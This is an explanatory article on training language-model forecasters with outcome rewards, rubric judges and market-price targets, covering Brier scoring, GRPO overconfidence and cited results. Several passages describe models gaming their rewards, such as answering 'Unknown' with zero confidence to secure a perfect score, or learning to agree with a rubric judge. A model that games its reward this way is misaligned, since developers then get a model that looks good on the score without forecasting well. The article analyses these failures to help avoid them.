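# Combining resolved outcomes with reasoning scores in rewards for AI forecasters and planners

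## How forecasts are scored and models are trained

A forecasting model is a language model that researches an open question, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and answers with a probability. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a numerical score, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Researchers call each complete attempt, from first search to final answer, a rollout, and they call its score the reward. Models that make plans, for instance by choosing trades, can learn the same way. The reward can come from what happened afterwards (an outcome reward), from a second language model's scores for the search and reasoning, or from both.

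Suppose a model produces two rollouts on the bill. In one, it reads the text, counts the declared votes, looks up how often bills at this stage have passed and gives a 70% chance of passage. In the other, it skims a headline about a different bill and answers 10%. On the day of the vote, two supporters miss their train and the bill fails by one vote. An outcome reward will favour the careless rollout because its forecast was closer to the result, so training will make the model a little more likely to skim headlines. A reasoning score would favour the careful rollout, but someone has to specify what counts as good reasoning, and a model that gets better at meeting that specification won't necessarily get better at forecasting.

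### Scoring a probability

A question resolves when its answer is known, and forecasts on it can then be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast scores 0 if it was certain and right, 1 if it was certain and wrong, and 0.25 if it was 50%, whatever the outcome. On the failed bill, the careful rollout scores 0.49 and the careless one 0.01. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that market prices had an average Brier score of 0.151 on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

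How much of a score is skill? Suppose the event has a true probability q. Nobody ever observes q. It is best to think of it as the share of cases that would end in "yes" among all the cases that look the same on the evidence available. The outcome is then 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, and the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

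The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the event, which no forecaster can reduce.

If q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 has a worse expected score, 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, which is no better than that of a 0.5 forecast. Yet when the event happens, as it does 70% of the time, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.01 and the 0.7 forecast scores 0.09. On a single question, then, the worse forecast has a 70% chance of getting the better score. The 0.7 forecast is better on average because it scores 0.49 against 0.81 when the event doesn't happen, and that difference of 0.32 is four times the 0.08 difference when it does. It takes many questions for this advantage to show reliably.

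The careless forecast of 10% does much worse. If the bill's true chance was 0.7, its expected score is 0.57, and it beats the careful forecast only three times in ten. Scoring against a single outcome catches wild errors fairly often, but it tends to reward mild overconfidence in the more likely outcome.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 can run the same calculation with 0.7 in place of q, and will find that no other report has a better expected score. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is also strictly proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define to mean that every other report has a worse expected score.

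Some plausible scoring rules are not strictly proper. If the score were the absolute difference |p − y|, its expected value at q = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and the best forecast would be 100%. Scoring a forecast only by whether it falls on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly so. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score, so training on correctness alone does not discourage overconfidence. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 for an event that occurs. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, and Turtel and colleagues point out that this bound limits how much a single surprising outcome can disrupt training.

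Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, and they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which makes their Brier score for a yes/no question −2(p − y)². Most recent work has switched to treating lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). A training reward has to rise with forecast quality, so Turtel and colleagues use −(p − y)².

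Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across a set of forecasts. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated "only in aggregate". About 70% of the events given that probability should occur. To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of events that occurred. A forecaster who answers 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 will fail this test if there are enough questions.

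A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose half the events in a set of questions have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A forecaster who always answers 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21. One who can tell the two kinds of event apart, and answers 0.9 and 0.5, is just as well calibrated but improves the average to 0.17. The Brier score rewards this extra quality as well as calibration. Gneiting and Raftery call it sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and take the goal of forecasting to be as much sharpness as calibration permits.

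### From scores to training

The most common training method in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model produces a group of rollouts on the same question, and a program scores each one. The program then subtracts the group's average from each score to get the rollout's advantage. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can push forecasters towards overconfidence. Training makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage less probable. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, while Turtel and colleagues used groups of four. GRPO runs often draw many samples per question because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning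 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Suppose four rollouts on one question give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the true probability is again 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Without the division, the advantages are these:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 |
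| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 |
| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 |

The 0.9 rollout gets the strongest upward push seven times in ten. In the other three, its downward push is nearly three times as strong, so the method favours 0.7 on average. That margin averages only about 0.02, while swings on a single question can be as large as 0.33.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, uses a learned value estimate instead of the group average. A value function, for language models usually a second network, is trained alongside the model to predict its reward, and the advantage depends on how far the actual reward departs from that prediction. An accurate value estimate for the four rollouts above would be −0.2325, their average expected reward. If the event happens, three of the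 four rollouts score above this estimate and become more probable; if it does not, all four score below it and become less probable. Under GRPO, by contrast, some rollouts become more probable on every question unless all the rewards are equal.

Estimating the value takes extra computing power and memory, since the second network is typically about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* gives another reason for dropping the estimate. A language model usually gets its reward only at the last token (a word or part of a word), which makes it hard to learn a value that is accurate at every earlier token.

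Both methods also restrain each update. PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average normalised score of 0.82 with that fraction set to 0.2, and −0.39 with no restraint, which was worse than the untrained starting point. GRPO keeps the clipping and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Such restraints are even more useful when the reward is noisy.

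Neither restraint addresses another weakness of outcome rewards, which is that they apply to the whole rollout. In the standard form of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model ran six sensible searches and one pointless one before a forecast that scored well, all seven become more probable. Xu and colleagues list this weak assignment of credit among the main drawbacks of outcome rewards, along with sparseness and high variance. For mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* also tried a reward model that scored each reasoning step separately. A step in a proof is either valid or invalid, but there is no such test for a step in a forecast, such as deciding how much weight to put on a minister's denial, so a developer who wants to reward it needs some other standard.

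### Scoring the reasoning

That standard is usually a process rubric, a list of criteria for the search, evidence and reasoning behind a forecast or plan. The judge is the language model that applies the rubric during training. Rubrics came into reinforcement learning through fields where a program cannot easily check the answer. For questions in medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had language models use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items per question and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A forecaster's judge has no reference answer while the question is open, so its rubric has to cover how the forecaster reached its probability.

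*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) includes the instructions for such a judge. Three criteria in their spirit, with weights added for illustration, would be:

- The probability follows from the evidence in the rollout, and each revision has a defensible direction and size (weight 3).
- The model opened and read the sources it relies on and did not trust the snippets on a search page (weight 2).
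- The model repeated searches that added nothing to the decision (weight −1).

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to add up such items. The judge answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the weight of the good properties present plus the weight of the bad properties absent, divided by the total weight, ignoring signs, so it lies between 0 and 1. The careful rollout on the bill would get (3 + 2 + 1)/6 = 1. The careless one would still get 1/6 for not repeating a search, which it could not do because it looked at only one headline. The forecasting judge in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* instead scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and must cite concrete evidence from the rollout for every score.

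Most of the remaining instructions limit what the judge may consider. It gives no credit for length, self-praise or the number of searches by themselves. It may not make its own forecast, which is a sensible precaution because the model could otherwise raise its score by learning to agree with the judge. The judge is also outcome-blind, meaning that it does not know how the event turned out. The whole reward therefore depends on the judge's opinion of the rollout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that work on rubric rewards has nearly always treated the judge as a fixed detail of the set-up, typically a single model.

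Hiding the result is meant to prevent outcome bias, people's habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had 20 students rate a physician's decision to operate on a heart patient, on a scale from −3 to 3. The same decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the odds in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again, even among those who said outcomes should not count.

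Developers have four broad ways of dealing with the two rollouts on the bill. First, they can train on outcomes alone and rely on a large number of questions to average out the luck. Baron and Hershey accept that repeated outcomes can be informative. Someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards can learn its share of red ones by drawing from it repeatedly, though not from a single draw. Second, developers can keep an accuracy score but replace the yes-or-no outcome with a cleaner target, such as a market price, which moves less by chance but reflects the traders' mistakes. Third, they can train on rubrics alone, which leaves the result out of the reward. Fourth, they can use a hybrid reward, which combines an outcome reward with a rubric score. They must then choose a rubric weight, the factor that multiplies the rubric score before the two are combined.

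## Training on resolved outcomes alone

The simplest way to train a forecaster is to score its probabilities against what happened and ignore how it reached them. Since early 2025, several groups have tried this on models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, and most improved. Some also became overconfident, avoided hard questions or gave the same answer every time, and much of the technical work goes into preventing these failures.

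### The case for outcomes

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, argue that a forecaster should learn from realised outcomes because predicting them is its whole purpose. They regard a score for good process as a proxy, which leaves a gap between what the model learns and what its developers want. Training on outcomes also requires no labelling, because the answers become known as events unfold. Their system draws about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites. A program can score a yes/no forecast by looking up the result, so the model can't raise its score by learning a judge's preferences.

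Under this reward, a model also does best by researching well and reporting what it believes. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that do their own research. It shows that under a strictly proper score, the model's average shortfall is the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the loss from not reading everything relevant that was available on the forecast date. The reporting gap is the loss from giving a probability that doesn't match what the model did read.

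In the earlier set of questions, half the events have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A model that misses the evidence separating them can do no better than answer 0.7 throughout, which raises its expected Brier score by 0.04. If it overstates its confidence and answers 0.8, the score rises by another 0.01. An outcome reward penalises both errors, so it can improve the model's searches without anyone specifying what a good search looks like. The proof assumes that the outcome itself doesn't leak into the model's research.

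Outcomes arrive late, so most researchers use questions that have already been resolved. A language model whose training data end before an election has no information about the result, so it can be trained to forecast that election even a year afterwards. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turns news archives into training data in this way. One language model generated three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. A second model discarded or rewrote questions that were ambiguous or gave the answer away, and after further filters 52,183 remained, about 7% of the original number. The answers are short names or places, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. Chandak and colleagues prefer these to yes/no questions because a model with bad reasoning will get about half of yes/no questions right, and training will then reinforce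 the bad reasoning.

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes generating about 10,000 yes/no questions in a similar way. Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 questions from Polymarket and showed them to the model in chronological order. They showed each question only once because they found that repeated passes led the model to memorise the outcomes.

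Han and colleagues wait for the answers instead. At 20:00 each day, the model forecasts events that should resolve the next day. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues discarded questions if no answer could be retrieved by then, which was an average of 36% of questions over five days of observation. The daily cycle works for tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but a question about next year's budget would still take a year to yield a reward.

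### What training has achieved

The table gives the main results. The studies use different questions and scales, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Study | Model trained | Training questions | Outcome reward | Result on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 from Polymarket, about 100,000 generated | Negative Brier score, plus adjustments for the text | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
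| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | 52,183 from news, 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Correctness plus Brier score | Better Brier score than the untrained GPT-OSS-120B |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion) | About 10,000 | Brier score | Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Han and colleagues | Three models of 3 to 8 billion | Up to 500 a day for 8 days | Negative Brier score | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved |
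| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) | 1,028 Polymarket events, 3,965 forecast dates | Negative Brier score, minus format penalties | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (on a scale of 0 to 2) |

Turtel and colleagues report that their model beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, which scored 0.202. Part of the margin comes from combining seven forecasts for each question. A second model, trained on the same questions with a modified GRPO, scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet against Polymarket's price on every test question. The seven-forecast model made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The model's bets did no better than chance where the market was confident.

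Chandak and colleagues tested their trained model, OpenForecaster, on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. It also improved calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting. This is some evidence that the models learned to state sensible probabilities in general, not just facts about the news.

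On the scale in Mantic's row, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would score 22.3, almost half of the trained model's 45.8. The trained model still scored marginally higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. Mantic trained only the last step, turning evidence already gathered by search agents into a probability. When Mantic removed both this evidence and the tools for building a probability distribution, training added 3 points instead of 7.

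I would put some distance between that result and the ones with stricter date rules.

 

The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned about the test period from questions that resolved later. Turtel and colleagues rule this out by making every test forecast come after the last training outcome.

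Ye and colleagues let the model search, read articles and run calculations during training, and had it forecast each event on several dates. To measure what it had learned, they saved the articles it found before and after training and had four models forecast from each set. The articles found after training lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model was forecasting. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, using the same articles, lowered it by about 0.06. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model's Brier score was also 0.035 lower than the untrained model's when neither had any articles, so a good part of what it learned was how to forecast with little evidence.

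Searching improved less, perhaps because a reward at the end of a long rollout gives little indication of whether any single search helped. In a related experiment, Ye and colleagues let the model keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next, and it did no better than without one (0.630 with the notebook, 0.626 without). They suggest that the notes didn't help because each date's reward depended only on that date's forecast, so the model wasn't rewarded for writing useful notes.

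Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster's recipe to the same model. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one test set but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They attribute the worse result to the recipe's fixed articles, which give the model no practice at searching. After this training, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Their scoring may also have contributed. The recipe produces one answer with a confidence, and they spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other options, even the unlikely ones.

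Markets still do better than the individual models in these comparisons. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the questions where Turtel and colleagues' best model scored 0.190. On events from March to May 2026, the crowd beat every model that Ye and colleagues scored against it, trained or untrained, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. AI systems come closer to matching top human forecasters. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic's system, which used off-the-shelf models with no forecasting training, beat the community forecast and most of the professionals in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament. As of late 2026, the best complete systems can compete with expert humans, and outcome training helps some models forecast as well as larger or stronger untrained ones. None of these studies shows a trained model forecasting better than a market overall.

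### How standard GRPO produces overconfidence

The overconfidence arises because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group's two rollouts answer 0.6 and 0.8. Both answers have an expected Brier score of 0.22, so training should favour neither. The table shows the advantage of the 0.8 rollout. The 0.6 rollout always gets the same advantage with the opposite sign.

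| Advantage of the 0.8 rollout | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average subtracted | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

In the first row, the loss is more than twice the size of the gain but happens less often, and over many questions the two cancel out. The division makes all gains and losses the same size, so only their frequency matters. The bolder forecast wins seven times in ten and has an average advantage of +0.4.

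Ye and colleagues, extending a 2025 analysis of yes/no questions by Bereket and Leskovec, work out where this leads. In a large group, the division replaces the true probability q of each outcome with a target proportional to q/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. (They add a small constant to σ, which makes little difference here.) If half of a large group answers 0.6 and half 0.8, σ is 0.06 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", and the target becomes

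(0.7/0.06) / (0.7/0.06 + 0.3/0.14) ≈ 0.84.

Once the forecasts have risen to 0.8 and 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.93, so the target moves further towards certainty as the model approaches it. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options. Subtracting the average does not cause these distortions, because it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged.

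Turtel and colleagues observed this effect in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, one output described it as extremely unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, and gave a probability of 0.000. When they removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline and also omits the division, had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on 10,000 questions.

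Ye and colleagues ran the most controlled test, training two pairs of models that differed only in whether the division was on. One pair used the Brier score as the reward and the other used the logarithmic score. With the division, the final Brier scores were 0.763 and 0.779, and without it they were 0.673 and 0.687. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Malformed answers explain some of the gap in the Brier-reward pair, where 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid with the division and only 3 without it. But the gap remained when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. The division did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

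Preference pairs can lose the same information. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, February 2025) uses pairs from self-play, in which the model produces two forecasts on a question and the one closer to the outcome becomes the preferred example. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour that example. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, pairs that record only which forecast came closer would rank 0.8 above 0.6 seven times in ten, just as GRPO does after the division. Turtel and colleagues' later paper cites this work as a success for DPO in forecasting but uses DPO only as a baseline.

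### Penalties and bonuses on the text

Removing the division solved one problem, but some answers from the model that Turtel and colleagues trained with their modified GRPO switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others trailed off into fragments. A Brier score depends only on the final probability, so it doesn't discourage nonsense in the reasoning that precedes it.

For their larger runs, Turtel and colleagues therefore added a scorer that reads the text. It deducts reward for out-of-place foreign-language passages, gibberish and failure to explain the answer, and it can add a bonus that rises with the quality of the explanation. The reward therefore depends on the text as well as the outcome, even though the paper's title calls the method outcome-based. With these measures in place, nonsense became rarer and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Turtel and colleagues do not give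 the size of the penalties or the bonus, and the published results do not show how much the explanation bonus contributed.

Ye and colleagues use a narrower adjustment and prove that it doesn't worsen forecasts at the optimum. They subtract up to 1 point for a badly formatted answer and up to 0.5 for calling tools that don't exist, and they never add points. The total reward therefore can't exceed the best possible forecasting score. If some best forecaster also formats everything correctly, it reaches this ceiling, and any other model that reaches it must forecast equally well. This assumption is reasonable because any probability can be written in a valid format. However, the proof applies only at the optimum. During training, a model can still raise its total reward by improving its format without changing its forecasts.

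For Turtel and colleagues' bonus, the equivalent assumption would be that a single forecaster could both make the best forecasts and write the explanations the scorer rates highest. This assumption is harder to take for granted.

### Adding correctness to the Brier score

Unlike yes/no questions, open-ended questions let a model get a perfect Brier score without making a useful forecast. The model has to name an answer and state its confidence in it, and the score is computed from that confidence, so the model can name something certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. For example, a forecaster asked who will be Ukraine's next prime minister could answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

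Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding a point for a correct answer, a method known as RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). If the stated confidence is c, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². Suppose the answer has a probability a of being right. The expected reward is then

a[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − a)c² = 2ac − c²,

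which is highest when c equals a, where it is a². The model does best by naming the likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right. RLCR can look like a hybrid reward because it has two parts, but both come from the resolved answer. It is a mixture of two outcome scores, one for the choice of answer and one for the confidence, and the reasoning earns nothing in either.

RLCR gives a model little incentive to guess on hard questions. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with 5% confidence has an expected reward of 0.0025, barely more than the 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this reward, which they call the Brier score, and it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. They then added a second point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward of the 5% guess to 0.0525. The best confidence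 to state is still 5%, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose while the Brier score stayed about as good.

Rewarding correctness alone improved accuracy, but the model's stated confidences became so poor that it would have scored better by always stating 0%.

Open-ended questions lose one advantage of outcome rewards because they need a judge to decide, for example, whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same answer. Chandak and colleagues use a small language model for this during training, and their manual checks found that it was right at least 95% of the time. Matching names is much easier than rating an argument, but it still leaves some room for error.

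### When single outcomes teach too little

The least encouraging results come from Levy's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy first measured the effect of luck using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received rewards based on the true answer. In another, Levy replaced the true answer with a random target of either 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 60 gave a target of 100 with 60% probability. A third version rewarded only the correct format.

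After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% of the problems right. The model trained on coin flips got about 65% right, slightly worse than the 67.5% for the model given no information about the answers. Results also varied noticeably from one set of coin flips to another.

Training on real questions went no better. Levy trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models consistently settled on answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to single outcomes being too noisy for efficient training at this scale.

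Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but regrets this in a later note, which says that it weakens the outcome-based results. On the mathematics problems, the division would push a correct answer of 60 towards 100, which could account for much of the damage there. It explains the 50% forecasts less well, since it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%. Han and colleagues improved models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with at most 4,000 questions, so small models can learn something from single outcomes.

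Levy had more success after replacing the outcomes with market prices. The reward measured how closely each forecast matched the current price on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic measure of agreement with the market, where higher is better. It overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable general model, which scored −0.62. When both received longer news summaries, Claude gained more from them. The test also used market prices as the right answers, so a model that copied all the traders' mistakes would have got the best possible score.

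## Replacing a single outcome with a less noisy target

Levy's better results with market prices suggest a simple remedy for noisy outcomes. A developer can still score only the final probability, without judging the reasoning, but score it against a less noisy target than a yes-or-no outcome. The clearest test so far comes from American football, where similar situations recur far more often than in politics.

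### Win rates instead of wins

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning a National Football League (NFL) game in progress. They used the betting market's forecast as a strong baseline. Rewarding the model based on game results failed because a single result is a noisy target and because the training updates corrupted the reasoning that the model wrote before its forecast.

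The second problem is likely with methods such as GRPO, because when an underdog wins, training reinforces whatever the model wrote before a forecast that overrated it. Xu and colleagues describe a related risk that a reward based on one realised outcome will teach a model to write rationales that explain the result rather than weigh the evidence available at the time.

Singh and colleagues replaced a game's result with the win rate of teams in the same state in past games. Suppose a team leads by three points with five minutes left and has the ball. If teams in that position won 35 of 50 past games, the target is 0.7, even if this team went on to lose. A program can calculate the target from old results, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

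Singh and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the training updates away from the reasoning. In direct prediction, the model gives a probability without reasoning first. With a gradient mask, the model still reasons first, but the update applies only to the tokens that state the forecast. They report that the masked model's forecast still follows from its reasoning, whereas after ordinary training it no longer does.

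With direct prediction, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had no training on the task. But its Brier score was no better than the frontier model's, and a tabular estimator, which needs no language model, did equally well. The market scored slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the other forecasters didn't have. This is a reasonable inference, since three very different methods reached the same score from the same inputs.

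The tie with the tabular estimator also shows how limited the result is, since a model that learns to reproduce past win rates is unlikely to outperform a good table of them. The mask also has a drawback for forecasters that do their own research. It excludes the reasoning and searches from the update, so training can't directly improve them, and the model can only learn to produce a better forecast from the work it already does.

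### What averaging gains and what it costs

A single outcome with true probability q has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The win rate over n independent games with the same q also has mean q, but its variance is q(1 − q)/n. For q = 0.7 and n = 50, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.0042, and the typical error falls from about 46 percentage points to about 6.5.

This makes each training step far more informative. With a target of exactly 0.7, the four rollouts in the earlier GRPO example would get their average advantages every time, without the large swings that single outcomes cause.

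A less noisy target also removes most of the overconfidence that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, the 0.8 forecast had an average advantage of +0.4. When the target is the win rate over 50 games, the 0.8 forecast is closer about 45% of the time, the 0.6 forecast is closer about 43% of the time, and the rest are ties, so the average advantage falls to less than +0.02.

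Averaging past games introduces bias when the games are not alike. Suppose the 50 past games match on score and clock, but the team now playing is stronger than most of the teams in them, which won only 60% of the time on average. The target now centres on 0.6. Its expected squared error is about 0.015, of which 0.01 comes from bias and 0.005 from noise. That is still far below the 0.21 for a single outcome. But averaging 21 separate outcomes would reduce the variance to 0.01, and more outcomes would reduce it further, while the bias would remain however long training continued. Adding team strength to the definition of the state would reduce the bias but leave fewer matching games.

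The cases also have to be independent, and plays from the same game are not, because they share one final result. If the 50 cases are five plays from each of ten games, the variance is 0.021, five times the figure above. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) simulated a simplified version of football in which the true win probabilities are known, and found that the dependence between plays substantially increased both the bias and the variance of the estimates.

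### Market prices

Most forecasting questions have no archive of matching cases, but some are traded on a market. A price is available while the question is still open, so training doesn't have to wait for an answer or rely on old questions whose answers might leak. Levy collected the news summary and the price at the same time, so the model and the traders could draw on the same public information. The price can still leak into the summary. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that 8 of the 1,024 summaries contained the current price or a figure close to it, too few to explain the trained models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

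Larger models did no better in Levy's experiments. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all scored between −0.42 and −0.31 on agreement with the market. Levy suspects that the short news summaries were limiting them, a problem that a better target can't fix. One summary included the mistaken conclusion that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down by the market's definition, and the model's forecast was 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

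A model also cannot gain by disagreeing with a market price that serves as its target. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the market price is 0.6. With a Brier reward based on the price, a forecast of 0.6 gets a perfect 0 and a forecast of 0.7 gets −0.01. With a reward based on outcomes, the forecast of 0.7 does better, averaging −0.21 against −0.22 for the forecast of 0.6. Training on prices therefore keeps the model's forecasts near the market's and penalises it for using information that traders have missed.

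A model trained on market prices need not copy every error in them. If the errors vary at random from one question to the next, a model that sees only the evidence can't predict them and will learn to average them out, which could leave it slightly more accurate than the prices it learned from. But it will learn any error that recurs. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) documents two systematic ways in which prices fail as probabilities, based on 23 million trades on the winners of sports matches at Kalshi, a large American exchange. Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance.

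Using a market signal alongside other information may raise this cap. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether announced company mergers will go through. It uses a probability inferred from the target company's share price as a training signal, and also fine-tunes the model on reasoning written with knowledge of how past deals ended. This is supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. On 404 later deals, the system had a Brier score of 0.151, against 0.199 for the calibrated market probabilities. Its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it had learned something other than the price.

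The comparison uses a class-balanced Brier score, which gives successes and failures equal total weight although about 84% of deals close. This weighting is useful for investors, who lose heavily when deals fail, but it makes the score improper. A forecaster who knew only the 84% base rate would do best by answering 50%. The lead over the market may therefore overstate how much better the probabilities are.

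### Evidence that arrives before the answer

Useful news about a question may appear every week, even if the question takes a year to resolve. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this news to improve Milkyway, a forecasting agent that returns to the same open question several times. After each attempt, the agent's forecast, reasons and sources go into a note. An editing step compares the notes, looks for what earlier attempts missed and writes short instructions for the next attempt. The instructions cover what to track, where to look and when to stay unsure, but may not include predicted answers or facts about the case.

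On a question about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, Milkyway first answered 35.20 because it had found the wrong statistic. It then received one instruction to limit its confidence until it found a figure for the right measure, and another on where to look. Its final forecast was 5.24, and the correct answer was 4.48. Two versions of the agent without these instructions, one with no memory and one with free-form notes, gave final forecasts of about 27.

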